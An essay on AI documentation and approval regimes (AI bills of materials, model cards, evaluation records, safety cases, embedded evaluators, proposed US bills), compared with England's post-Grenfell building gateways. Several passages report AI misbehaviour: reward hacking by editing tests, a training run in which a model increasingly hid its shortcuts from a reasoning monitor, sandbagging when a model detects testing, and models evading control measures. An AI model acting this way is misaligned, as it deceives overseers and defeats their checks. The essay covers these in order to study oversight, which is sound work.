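An AI bill of materials can list the hashes and licences together with the base model, the datasets and the other software in the system. Two established formats for listing software components, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI. Companies tend to choose SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, to track licences and origins, and CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP, to track vulnerabilities.

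SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added fields for AI models and for datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how an open working group of 92 people developed them over 82 meetings. The group started with 103 candidate fields and settled on 20 for models and 18 for datasets. The fields can record most of what the hospital wants to know, including where the data came from, how it was cleaned, known biases, sensitive personal data and the model's limitations.

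Only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields in SPDX are compulsory. The group behind the standard kept this number low because it thought people would ignore a more demanding one. A company can therefore produce a valid bill of materials that leaves out most of the safety information. This may have been the right choice for a new voluntary standard, but a regulator that required only "an SPDX file" would get very little of that information.

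Rajbahadur and colleagues checked the design by comparing it with laws and ethical standards, mapping it to six industrial uses, interviewing ten practitioners and trying it at a multinational company. At the company, the format covered the existing legal and ethics checklists and could generate parts of a model card. This is reasonable evidence that the format covers the right information, but it doesn't show that companies will record that information accurately outside a study.

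In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) built a prototype for CycloneDX that writes most of the list automatically. It is meant for secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as patient files. While an analysis runs, the software records the hash of the model file, the source of the training data, the versions of the surrounding programs and the settings in use. It also hashes the results, so that someone can later trace a published finding to the model that produced it.

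The team tested the prototype on a system for predicting cancer outcomes and compared it with keeping notes by hand and with an ordinary software list. They report that repeat runs reproduced the original with 98.7% fidelity and needed 63% less manual oversight. But the facility was simulated, and the cancer model was a collection of decision trees, far smaller than a modern language model. The results show that the method can work under good conditions.

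Radanliev and colleagues also warn that existing tools for listing software components often give different results for the same software. An auditor who compares lists from two tools therefore can't tell whether a difference between them means the system has changed.

### Passports for medical AI

Two European research projects have tried to document a medical model from the first patient data to its use in a hospital, and both groups call the resulting record a passport.

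Kalokyri and colleagues built their passport for a prostate cancer project with scans from more than 14,300 patients. Their software runs alongside the developers' usual tools. It saves each version of the data and code, the training settings, the test scores and the final model, and gives each an identifier. Developers still have to write the rest themselves, including the model's purpose, its risks and any ethical concerns. To limit the volume, the passport covers only the final model and leaves out the details of failed attempts, which an investigator might sometimes want.

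As a demonstration, the team documented the development of a model that outlines suspected tumours on prostate scans. They say several institutions use the software, but only project members could get the code. The part for monitoring a model after release did not exist yet, so the passport was a good record of a model's development but contained nothing about what happened to it afterwards.

The second passport is for tools that predict and manage heart failure. Sinaci, Postaci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI*, reduced 38 candidate types of information to 32 and built a website around them, whose code anyone can download. Users can produce different reports for doctors, developers and regulators from the same record. A log records who changes each entry and when, and the finished passport can carry a digital signature.

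The main outside feedback on this passport came from 21 people at a workshop in Lisbon, who voted in live polls on questions such as what a doctor's version should include. The team simplified the reports in response. Neither project tested whether hospitals make safer decisions with a passport than without one, or whether the entries stay accurate after a few years of ordinary use.

The prototypes are good at recording file versions, settings and scores as they are created, which removes a lot of clerical work and many honest mistakes. But none of them can work out what a model is for or which patients the data leaves out, so somebody still has to write these things down.

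### How often the information exists

The best figures on ordinary practice come from Hugging Face, the largest website for publishing and downloading models. Each model can have a model card, which contains prose for human readers and a block of labelled fields for software. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the fields for all 1,922,385 models on the site on 8 August 2025. The fields listed a training dataset for only 136,890 models (7.1%) and a base model for 29.6%.

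The 7.1% figure counts only what developers entered in the dataset field, so it misses any who described their data in the text of the card or in a separate paper. It would also include a developer who named only one of fifty datasets. An earlier study that Jewitt and colleagues cite put the share at about 14%.

Most of these models also matter little in practice. Many are experiments, duplicates or student exercises, and only 148,729 had even one "like" from another user. Jewitt and colleagues took that group, added the models they were based on, and could trace 39,942 of the resulting 152,246 (about 26%) to an identifiable dataset. This is much higher than 7.1%, partly because a model could also be traced through an earlier model it was based on, but roughly three-quarters of the more popular models still had no traceable data.

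The team then searched public programs on the code-sharing site GitHub for signs that the models were in real use. Of the models with traceable data, 6,664 appeared in programs that at least one other user had endorsed. This count excludes private use by companies, which may well include the uses where safety matters most.

A declared dataset is less useful if readers cannot find it or read its licence. The researchers found 12,514 different dataset names declared for the popular models and their ancestors, but could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset on the site. Licence information was even less complete. Of 1,015 datasets labelled as reusable by almost anyone, only 36 included the full text of the licence. The search may have missed some texts in oddly named files, although in a check it found 93.6% of what a complete scan would have found.

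Model cards are far more common than declared datasets. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The median card was about 238 words long, and the shortest had 11 characters. Because cards of any length were counted, the 67% is a poor measure of how many models have useful documentation. The researchers also found that cards tend to get shorter from one generation of fine-tuned models to the next, with more text from templates and automatic tools.

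Both studies cover downloadable models. Many of the most widely used systems run on their developers' own servers and have no files on Hugging Face, so the public has little information about them beyond the developer's model card and the summaries that EU and Californian law now require.

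## Recording evaluations and the safety argument

Test results take up much of a typical model card. People copy them into sales brochures, tenders and risk assessments, often leaving out the test conditions. Without those conditions, nobody can safely apply a result to a new version of the product, or to the same version in a different setting.

The building trade has already seen how badly this can go. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's second report describes three cases:

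- Kingspan, an insulation manufacturer, relied for years on a 2005 fire test of its K15 boards, although it had changed the product in 2006.
- Arconic, which made the panels on the tower, knew that they burned far more fiercely when bent into hanging trays than when riveted flat. It did not give the test results for the trays to the body that certified the panels. Grenfell had the trays.
- Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, passed a large fire test with a wall that contained extra fire-resistant boards, and then described the wall without mentioning them.

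The laboratories did carry out these tests, but buyers did not know which version of the product had been tested, how it was mounted, or what was protecting it. An AI system has many more settings than a wall, and its operators can change most of them in seconds.

### What an evaluation record needs

Suppose the software firm in the hospital example tests its letter-sorting system before selling it. No law sets out the exact list of fields below, but a later reader would need all of them. The entries are invented.

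| Field | Entry | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Release 2.1, with hashes of the weights and settings | The result may not hold for release 2.2 |
| System instructions | Full text, including "if in doubt, mark as urgent" | Deleting one line could change the score |
| Tools | None; no link to the appointment system | The link may introduce new errors |
| Safeguards | Filter for phrases such as "suspected cancer" switched on | Without the filter, the system may miss more |
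| Effort spent on getting the best performance | Twelve versions of the instructions, tried on a separate set of letters | Shows whether the score is flattering |
| Sample | 400 letters, 40 of them urgent; six about children, one of them urgent | Shows which patients the test covered |
| Grader | Two doctors, with a third to settle disagreements | A different grader might set a different standard |
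| Result and uncertainty | Found 38 of the 40 urgent letters: 95%, with a plausible range of 83% to 99% | The true rate could be much worse than the headline |
| Who ran it | The firm's own staff | The firm wanted a good result |
| Decision it supported | Sale to clinics for adults | Nobody has judged it good enough for children |

A brochure might summarize these results as "97% accurate". That figure is correct if the system also sorted 350 of the 360 routine letters correctly, but a system that marked every letter as routine would have been 90% accurate.

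If the hospital receives 20 urgent letters a day, the system misses one of them at a 95% success rate and more than three at 83%. The range covers only chance differences in which letters ended up in the test. It doesn't account for a new hospital whose letters are different. For a children's hospital, a test with one urgent letter about a child provides almost no evidence.

The meaning of the effort field depends on the test. When a developer tests for a dangerous ability, such as writing malicious software, a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Researchers call this elicitation, and it may require giving the model better tools, more attempts or extra training. With the letter sorter, extra effort could instead make the score misleadingly high. If the firm had tried dozens of instructions on the same 400 letters and reported the best score, that score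 would have been partly luck.

Testers turn safeguards on or off depending on the question they want to answer. Testing with safeguards on shows more about what ordinary users will see, while testing with them off shows more about what somebody could do after stealing the weights, or after downloading an open-weight model and removing its safeguards. A record that omits this setting can easily mislead, because a low score might mean that the model lacks an ability or only that a safeguard blocked it.

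Adopters use evaluation results to decide how closely people need to check the system's work. A single average score hides low accuracy on individual topics. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that low accuracy on an important topic makes harm more likely when people use the system for that topic.

### Why training history belongs with the test

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs of bad behaviour. One such behaviour is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes.

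In October 2026, Google disclosed a mistake that shows how training can undermine this kind of check. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. A monitor that relied on the model's own account would have missed these shortcuts.

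According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. An assessor who only searched the reasoning for such words would have concluded that the model was behaving much better, whereas knowing about the penalty would have led them to distrust the reasoning and examine the solutions.

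This was a small run that did not contribute to any product. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. The comparison supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change, although it covers only two runs.

An evaluation record therefore also needs a field for whether training rewarded or punished anything close to what the test measures. This field is hard to fill in completely because developers can only record mistakes they have noticed. The problem also goes beyond accidents. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that when companies report good results on tests of a model's trustworthiness, it is hard to tell whether their training taught the model to game those tests.

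### The safety case

A safety case shows why people thought the system was safe enough, which test records alone do not, however accurate they are. It links each piece of evidence to a claim and the claims to a decision.

The Building Safety Act requires the principal accountable person for an occupied high-rise to write the safety case report, which the regulator examines when deciding whether to issue a building assessment certificate. Owners must reassess the fire and structural risks at regular intervals and whenever they have reason to suspect that the current assessment is no longer valid.

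The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has promoted safety cases for AI since 2024. Its researchers helped to write *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which sets out an argument that a model cannot give significant help with cyberattacks. The developer identifies how an attacker might use the model, chooses tasks that represent those attacks, and shows that the model fails them even when skilled testers do their best to help it succeed. The argument fails if the developer overlooked a kind of attack, if the tasks were harder than real attacks, or if the testers did not try hard enough.

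Once a model can do dangerous tasks, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability, and has to rely on safeguards instead. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) also considers that the model itself might try to get around those safeguards. The main evidence in this safety case comes from an exercise in which testers make a model act as an adversary to see whether the developer's monitors and access limits contain it.

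The hospital's safety case could be much simpler. Its main claim might be that no urgent referral waits more than two days because of the system, with three supporting claims:

1. The system recognises nearly all urgent letters. The evidence is the test of 400 letters, and the assumption is that the hospital's letters resemble them.
2. Clerks catch most of the urgent letters that it misses. The evidence is a trial in which they caught nine out of ten, and the assumption is that a clerk reads every letter marked routine on the day it arrives.
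3. Staff can sort the letters by hand if the system fails. The evidence is a practice run, and the assumption is that enough of them still know how.

Suppose a manager learns that nobody reads the routine letters on busy days, something the booking clerks have known for months. The assumption behind the second claim is false, so the hospital has to reopen that branch. It does not need to repeat the test of 400 letters or the practice run.

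The hospital does need to look again at the main claim, which relied on the first two claims together. With 20 urgent letters a day and a 95% success rate, the system misses about one a day. If clerks catch nine in ten of the missed letters, about one gets past both checks every ten working days. If nobody reads the routine letters, about one gets past on every busy day. A 95% success rate that was acceptable with a second check may be too low without one.

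People can trace a problem this way only if somebody wrote the assumptions down beside the claims. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that connects claims to measurements from real use and flags the affected part of the argument when a measurement goes outside its limits. The hospital could use the number of routine letters still unread at six o'clock each evening as one such measurement.

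Safety cases can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case was riddled with errors. Many of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI developer that has already announced a release date could easily treat its safety case the same way.

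### What developers must write and who reads it

For the most capable models, three kinds of document now contain some of this information.

| | Model report under the EU Code of Practice | SB 53 transparency report | Company system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Developers that signed the code's safety chapter | Developers of frontier models; only the largest must cover risk assessments | Any developer that chooses to |
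| Evaluations | Results, with sample inputs and outputs, and the access given to evaluators | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, and the role of outside evaluators | Up to the company |
| Safety argument | Why the risks are acceptable, and what would undermine that judgement | No specific requirement | Up to the company |
| Main reader | The EU's AI Office | The public | The public |

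The European model report comes closest to a safety case. The developer must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which amounts to listing its assumptions. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

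In California, a company can use its system card as its transparency report if the card covers what the law requires. The company may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of removing it. It must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator might still find the original if an accident happens within that period.

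System cards have no standard structure, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues note, which makes products hard to compare. Their timing and length have also varied widely. In April 2025, Google published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert called the document "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, with separate sections on elicitation, external testing, key assumptions, and whether the model can tell that it is being tested and deliberately underperform.

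None of this would help the hospital much. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The European code is also mainly about very large harms, so a developer could comply with both without testing its model on a referral letter.

If the letter-sorting system counted as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the software firm would have to keep test logs, as well as test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The hospital would not receive these automatically, but the instructions for use would have to state the level of accuracy the firm had tested and any known circumstances that might affect it.

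### Assessors inside the companies

A regulator or customer who reads these documents still depends on the developer's account of its own tests. In October and November 2026, two developers announced that they were letting outside assessors work inside their companies.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an assessor might want to be embedded at the developer. Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But a developer may use a model internally long before then, and some of the worst risks could arise during that period. The risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and an outsider with access only to the finished model cannot check those procedures.

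Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. Anthropic has instead given "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

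Redactions can still remove important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where evidence is missing, although they cannot check it.

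The arrangement has already produced one public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A company that evaluates its own models has an incentive to place a borderline result below the threshold, so a second opinion is probably most valuable in cases like this.

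An older review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Even so, a veto weakens every review published under it, because readers cannot tell whether the company blocked a less favourable one.

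OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce and Apollo Research have published details of their terms.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. The assessors can use a few models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read the models' raw reasoning, transcripts of earlier tests and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce.

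Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. That is better than having no full copy outside the research team, but the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment and is not a regulator.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers more of a model's life by looking at training, evaluations and internal use. Six staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them, or their successors, under control, and whether anyone could detect such plans in a model's reasoning. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

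OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but argued that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

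### How complete the published records are

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) is the broadest recent check on AI documentation. The researchers first examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and rated the coverage of each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and performance scores, but about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards also used 97 different section names for information about usage and 52 for evaluation, so even a reader who knows what to look for may have trouble finding it.

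The team then scored 50 models automatically. For each topic, software searched the public web for documents, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. The whole process cost less than $3. Safety evaluations were worth 25 points out of 100, and critical risks such as cyberattacks and child safety were worth 20. Developers including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most others scored below 60%.

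The 50 models together lost the most points on deception, 148 of a possible 200. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

These scores measure how much a company wrote, as judged by language models that may share blind spots. Companies earn no separate points for reporting sample size, uncertainty, elicitation or whether the safeguards were on. A company could therefore score well while leaving out much of what a later user would need to reuse its results.

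The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, reports much less favorable results. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using information from the companies themselves or from public documents. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although changes to the indicators and the list of companies account for some of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI, one of the best performers in the automated study, scored 14.

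The two studies did not assess exactly the same models, but most of the gap probably comes from what they measured. The index covers the whole process of making and selling a model, including its training data, computing power and effects on society, whereas Mamirov and colleagues gave nearly half their points to safety tests and critical risks. A company can publish a lot about how its model refuses dangerous requests and almost nothing about how it made the model.

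A smaller study, *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), compared ten model cards with 26 ethical guidelines to see how much of what the guidelines ask developers to document appears in the cards. Earlier researchers had praised five of the ten. All the cards gave some account of the data, the training or the test results, but none explained how the developer would make sure that the model stayed accurate.

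## Approval points that depend on the record

A developer can usually release an AI model with a thin model card because nobody outside the company has to accept the card first. In England, a client with equally thin plans for a residential tower cannot lawfully start building, because the plans must first pass an approval point called a gateway.

### Gateway one: planning permission

Anyone who wants to build a tall residential building needs planning permission from the local planning authority, usually the council. The application must include a fire statement, which covers matters such as whether fire engines can get close enough. The council must then consult a national safety body, which normally has 21 days to reply. When the Building Safety Regulator described the process to a parliamentary committee in 2025, that body was the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace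 safety agency.

The HSE could only advise. The council decides how much weight to give an objection and can grant permission despite one. Even so, designs seem to have improved. The HSE objected to 57% of applications in 2022 and 17% in 2024. The regulator partly credits the industry for thinking about fire earlier, and partly credits new guidance that tall blocks should have at least two staircases. Most of the early objections were to designs with a single staircase, so the guidance may explain much of the fall.

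### Gateway two: before construction

The client next applies to the Building Safety Regulator for permission to build. The application must include the drawings, the control plans, the compliance statement, the fire and emergency file, a plan for reporting serious safety problems, and a declaration about the competence of the people the client has appointed. The team that examines it typically includes a registered building inspector and a fire safety professional. The regulator must also consult the local fire service, which has at least 15 working days to respond.

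The regulator must by law decide within 12 weeks for a new building and 8 weeks for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees in writing to a longer period. It has missed many of these deadlines. A missed deadline does not count as approval, but the applicant can ask the housing secretary to decide instead.

Under *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, the regulator must approve an application for a new building unless it has at least one of these faults:

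- It does not include everything the regulations require.
- It is not detailed enough for the regulator to tell whether the work would comply.
- It shows that the work would break the building regulations.
- It shows that the client's procedures, including those for keeping the golden thread, would probably break the rules.

The regulator can reject a safe design because the drawings are too vague to prove that it is safe, or because the client has no credible plan for keeping the record.

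No work may start without approval. Under the old system, builders could begin while the building control authority was checking the plans, and for lower buildings they still can. The regulator can also order the client to report when the work reaches a certain point and to leave it uncovered for a set time, so an inspector can look at the fire barriers before the plasterboard goes up.

### Approving a project in parts

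Few clients know every detail of a tower before construction starts, so the regulations let them apply for approval in stages. The client first submits full plans for the first stage, such as the foundations, with a summary of the rest and an estimated start date for each later stage. Every later stage needs its own approval before work on it begins.

If an application has one of the faults listed above, the regulator can still approve it with requirements, provided the client consents in writing. The regulator can require the client to supply a missing document within a set period, or forbid work beyond a certain point until it has approved the document. For example, if the client has not yet settled the design of the smoke control system, the regulator could let the concrete frame go up but forbid installation of the system until it has approved the drawings.

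Work on an existing building's external walls, staircases, internal layout or fire safety measures requires the full set of documents. For smaller jobs, the client can send a shorter application, and the regulator can ask for the remaining documents.

With staged approval, each approval makes the next stage harder to refuse. An official who finds a serious fault in the plans for a building's upper floors can still refuse them, but by then the client has half a building and a large loan, and will push hard for approval.

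### Gateway three: before anyone moves in

When the work is finished, the client applies for a completion certificate. The application includes plans of the building as built, the latest versions of the approved documents, and the log of changes. The principal contractor and principal designer must sign declarations that they fulfilled their duties. If either does not sign, the client must explain why. The client and the future accountable person also sign a statement that the handover information has been transferred.

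The regulator has eight weeks to decide, again unless the applicant agrees to longer. It must consult the fire service and arrange an inspection. The regulator has to approve a gateway two application unless it finds a fault, but it has to refuse a gateway three application unless it is satisfied, after taking all reasonable steps, that the work complies with the building regulations, that the main documents are complete and accurate, and that the new owner has received all the required information. The log of changes has to be complete, but the regulator does not have to be satisfied that it is accurate. This omission is odd because an examiner needs the log to compare the finished building with the design approved at gateway two.

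An accountable person who lets residents move in without a certificate commits an offence. A client who wants to open the lower floors early can apply for a partial certificate. The certificate is evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that the building complies with the regulations, so a court could still find that it does not.

The regulator told the committee about a building it had refused to approve at this stage. The London Fire Brigade's principal fire engineer inspected the newly completed building and found multiple failures in its fire safety systems, and the regulator withheld approval until the companies responsible had fixed them. The building had moved into the new regime from the old one, so it is a poor test of the golden thread, but it does show why an inspection is needed as well as a file.

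### Why permission makes people keep records

Before 2023, builders already had to hand over fire safety information, but residents could move in even if the builders hadn't done so. Now a poor file may delay occupation and leave the client paying interest on an empty building. This gives the client a reason to chase contractors for documents while they are still on site and still want to be paid.

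The pressure to have a complete record is greatest just before each gateway. A client could neglect the file for a year, then pay consultants to reconstruct it in the last month, and an examiner might struggle to tell the result from a record kept throughout. After gateway three, the accountable persons still need a building assessment certificate when the regulator calls for an application, but a refusal does not oblige residents to leave.

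There is little direct evidence yet that the gateways produce better records. The regulator says that gateway two demands more clarity and rigour than the old system, but that a significant proportion of applications do not show how the building will comply. Even with the threat of refusal, then, some applicants have not learned what a good application looks like.

### Who can refuse an AI system

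Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, the provider needs no outside approval. It checks its own system against the Act, signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark.

An outside organisation called a notified body must examine some systems that identify or categorise people by their faces or other physical traits, mainly when the provider has not fully applied official technical standards. Notified bodies also examine AI in products such as medical devices if the safety law for those products already requires an outside check. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system.

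The checks on hospital software could therefore differ depending on how it is classified. The software firm could approve its own product for sale if the product were high-risk only because it sorted emergency patients. If the product were also a medical device that needed outside assessment, a notified body could block its sale.

EU law has no equivalent of the notified body for general-purpose models. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must normally give the AI Office their model report by the time they release the model, but they need not wait for an answer. The European Commission can later demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or at release. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but it cannot refuse a release.

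Chinese authorities can hold back an AI model before launch. Under the country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register a public-facing service with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, before offering it.

Where no such rule applies, the company decides for itself. Some large developers have published frameworks setting out when they would hold a model back, and their executives decide whether those conditions apply. Around 2023, OpenAI called for governments to license the most powerful models. Lawmakers have since moved towards requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

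### The American proposals of 2026

In the United States, the idea of letting the government stop a model returned in 2026. President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported in June. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill released a few days later, would have required developers to publish a report before or at release, much as California does, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September, Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models, though their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

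Three proposals were prominent by 4 December 2026, but none was law. The AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that all three would let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to creating an approval point. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

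The FRONTIER Act would instead have developers publish a report before or at release, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". These terms are in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, which describes the original version. That version went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on frontier safety, but Trahan has since revised the bill, and it would now leave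 stronger state laws alone. Transformer says the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

The three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had only an outline when they announced it on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes planned civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Transformer, the discussion draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

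| Arrangement | Who decides on release or occupation | Can anyone outside refuse beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateways two and three | Building Safety Regulator | Yes |
| EU conformity assessment, most listed uses | Provider | No |
| EU conformity assessment, some biometric systems and regulated products | Provider, once it has a certificate | Yes, the notified body |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | No |
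| California's SB 53 | Developer | No |
| China's rules for public generative AI services | Company, once it has registered the service | Yes, the Cyberspace Administration |
| Company safety framework | Developer | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer | Only by emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act, outline | Developer, as far as the sponsors have announced | Only in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Government | Yes |

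### Approving a model or stopping one

A power to approve and a power to stop can both keep a dangerous model off the market, but they affect the record very differently. A vague file counts against a developer that needs approval, as it does at gateway two, but it may help a developer that the government can stop only by proving an imminent danger, because officials have less evidence to work with. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by requiring the very largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. However, access to the records would not give the verifier results from tests the developer never ran or reasons nobody wrote down.

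Emergency powers also have advantages, since they do not delay the many models that turn out to be harmless and can apply to a model already in use. But they work only if the developer is able to carry out the order. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.

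Officials who lack powers designed for the purpose may improvise. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) criticises the Commerce Department for putting export controls on Anthropic's Fable model without due process, using powers not designed for AI. A statute with deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal would be fairer to the company and leave a better account of why the government acted.

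An approval system needs more staff than an emergency power because somebody has to examine every model, including the harmless ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, warns that an approval requirement would be effective only to the extent that the reviewing agency had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that, with roughly five leading developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also recommends that the government do the assessments at first, since no independent private market for them exists yet. England's experience supports the warning about capacity.

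### Where an AI gate could sit

Unlike a building, an AI model has no single completion date. Its developer may use early versions inside the company, give outside testers access, release it to a few customers and then keep changing it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. A rule requiring approval "before deployment" in this sense would not cover months of use by the company's own staff.

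A gate before training would be the closest equivalent to gateway two. Before it spent the money and promised customers a product, the developer would have to write down its data sources, its planned tests and the results that would make it stop. It would also have to show that it could protect the model's weights from theft, which is possible as soon as the model exists. EU law already has a small version of this. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold for computing power, but it does not need permission to continue.

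A training plan is a much poorer guide to a model than drawings are to a building. Nobody can reliably tell from the plan what the model will be able to do, so examiners would mostly be judging the developer's promises. Computing power is also a crude way to choose which plans to examine, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. Staged approval might help. A regulator could let training begin on condition that it not go beyond a certain point until the developer had submitted test results and the regulator had approved them. Pauses for approval could be expensive, especially if the examiners were slow.

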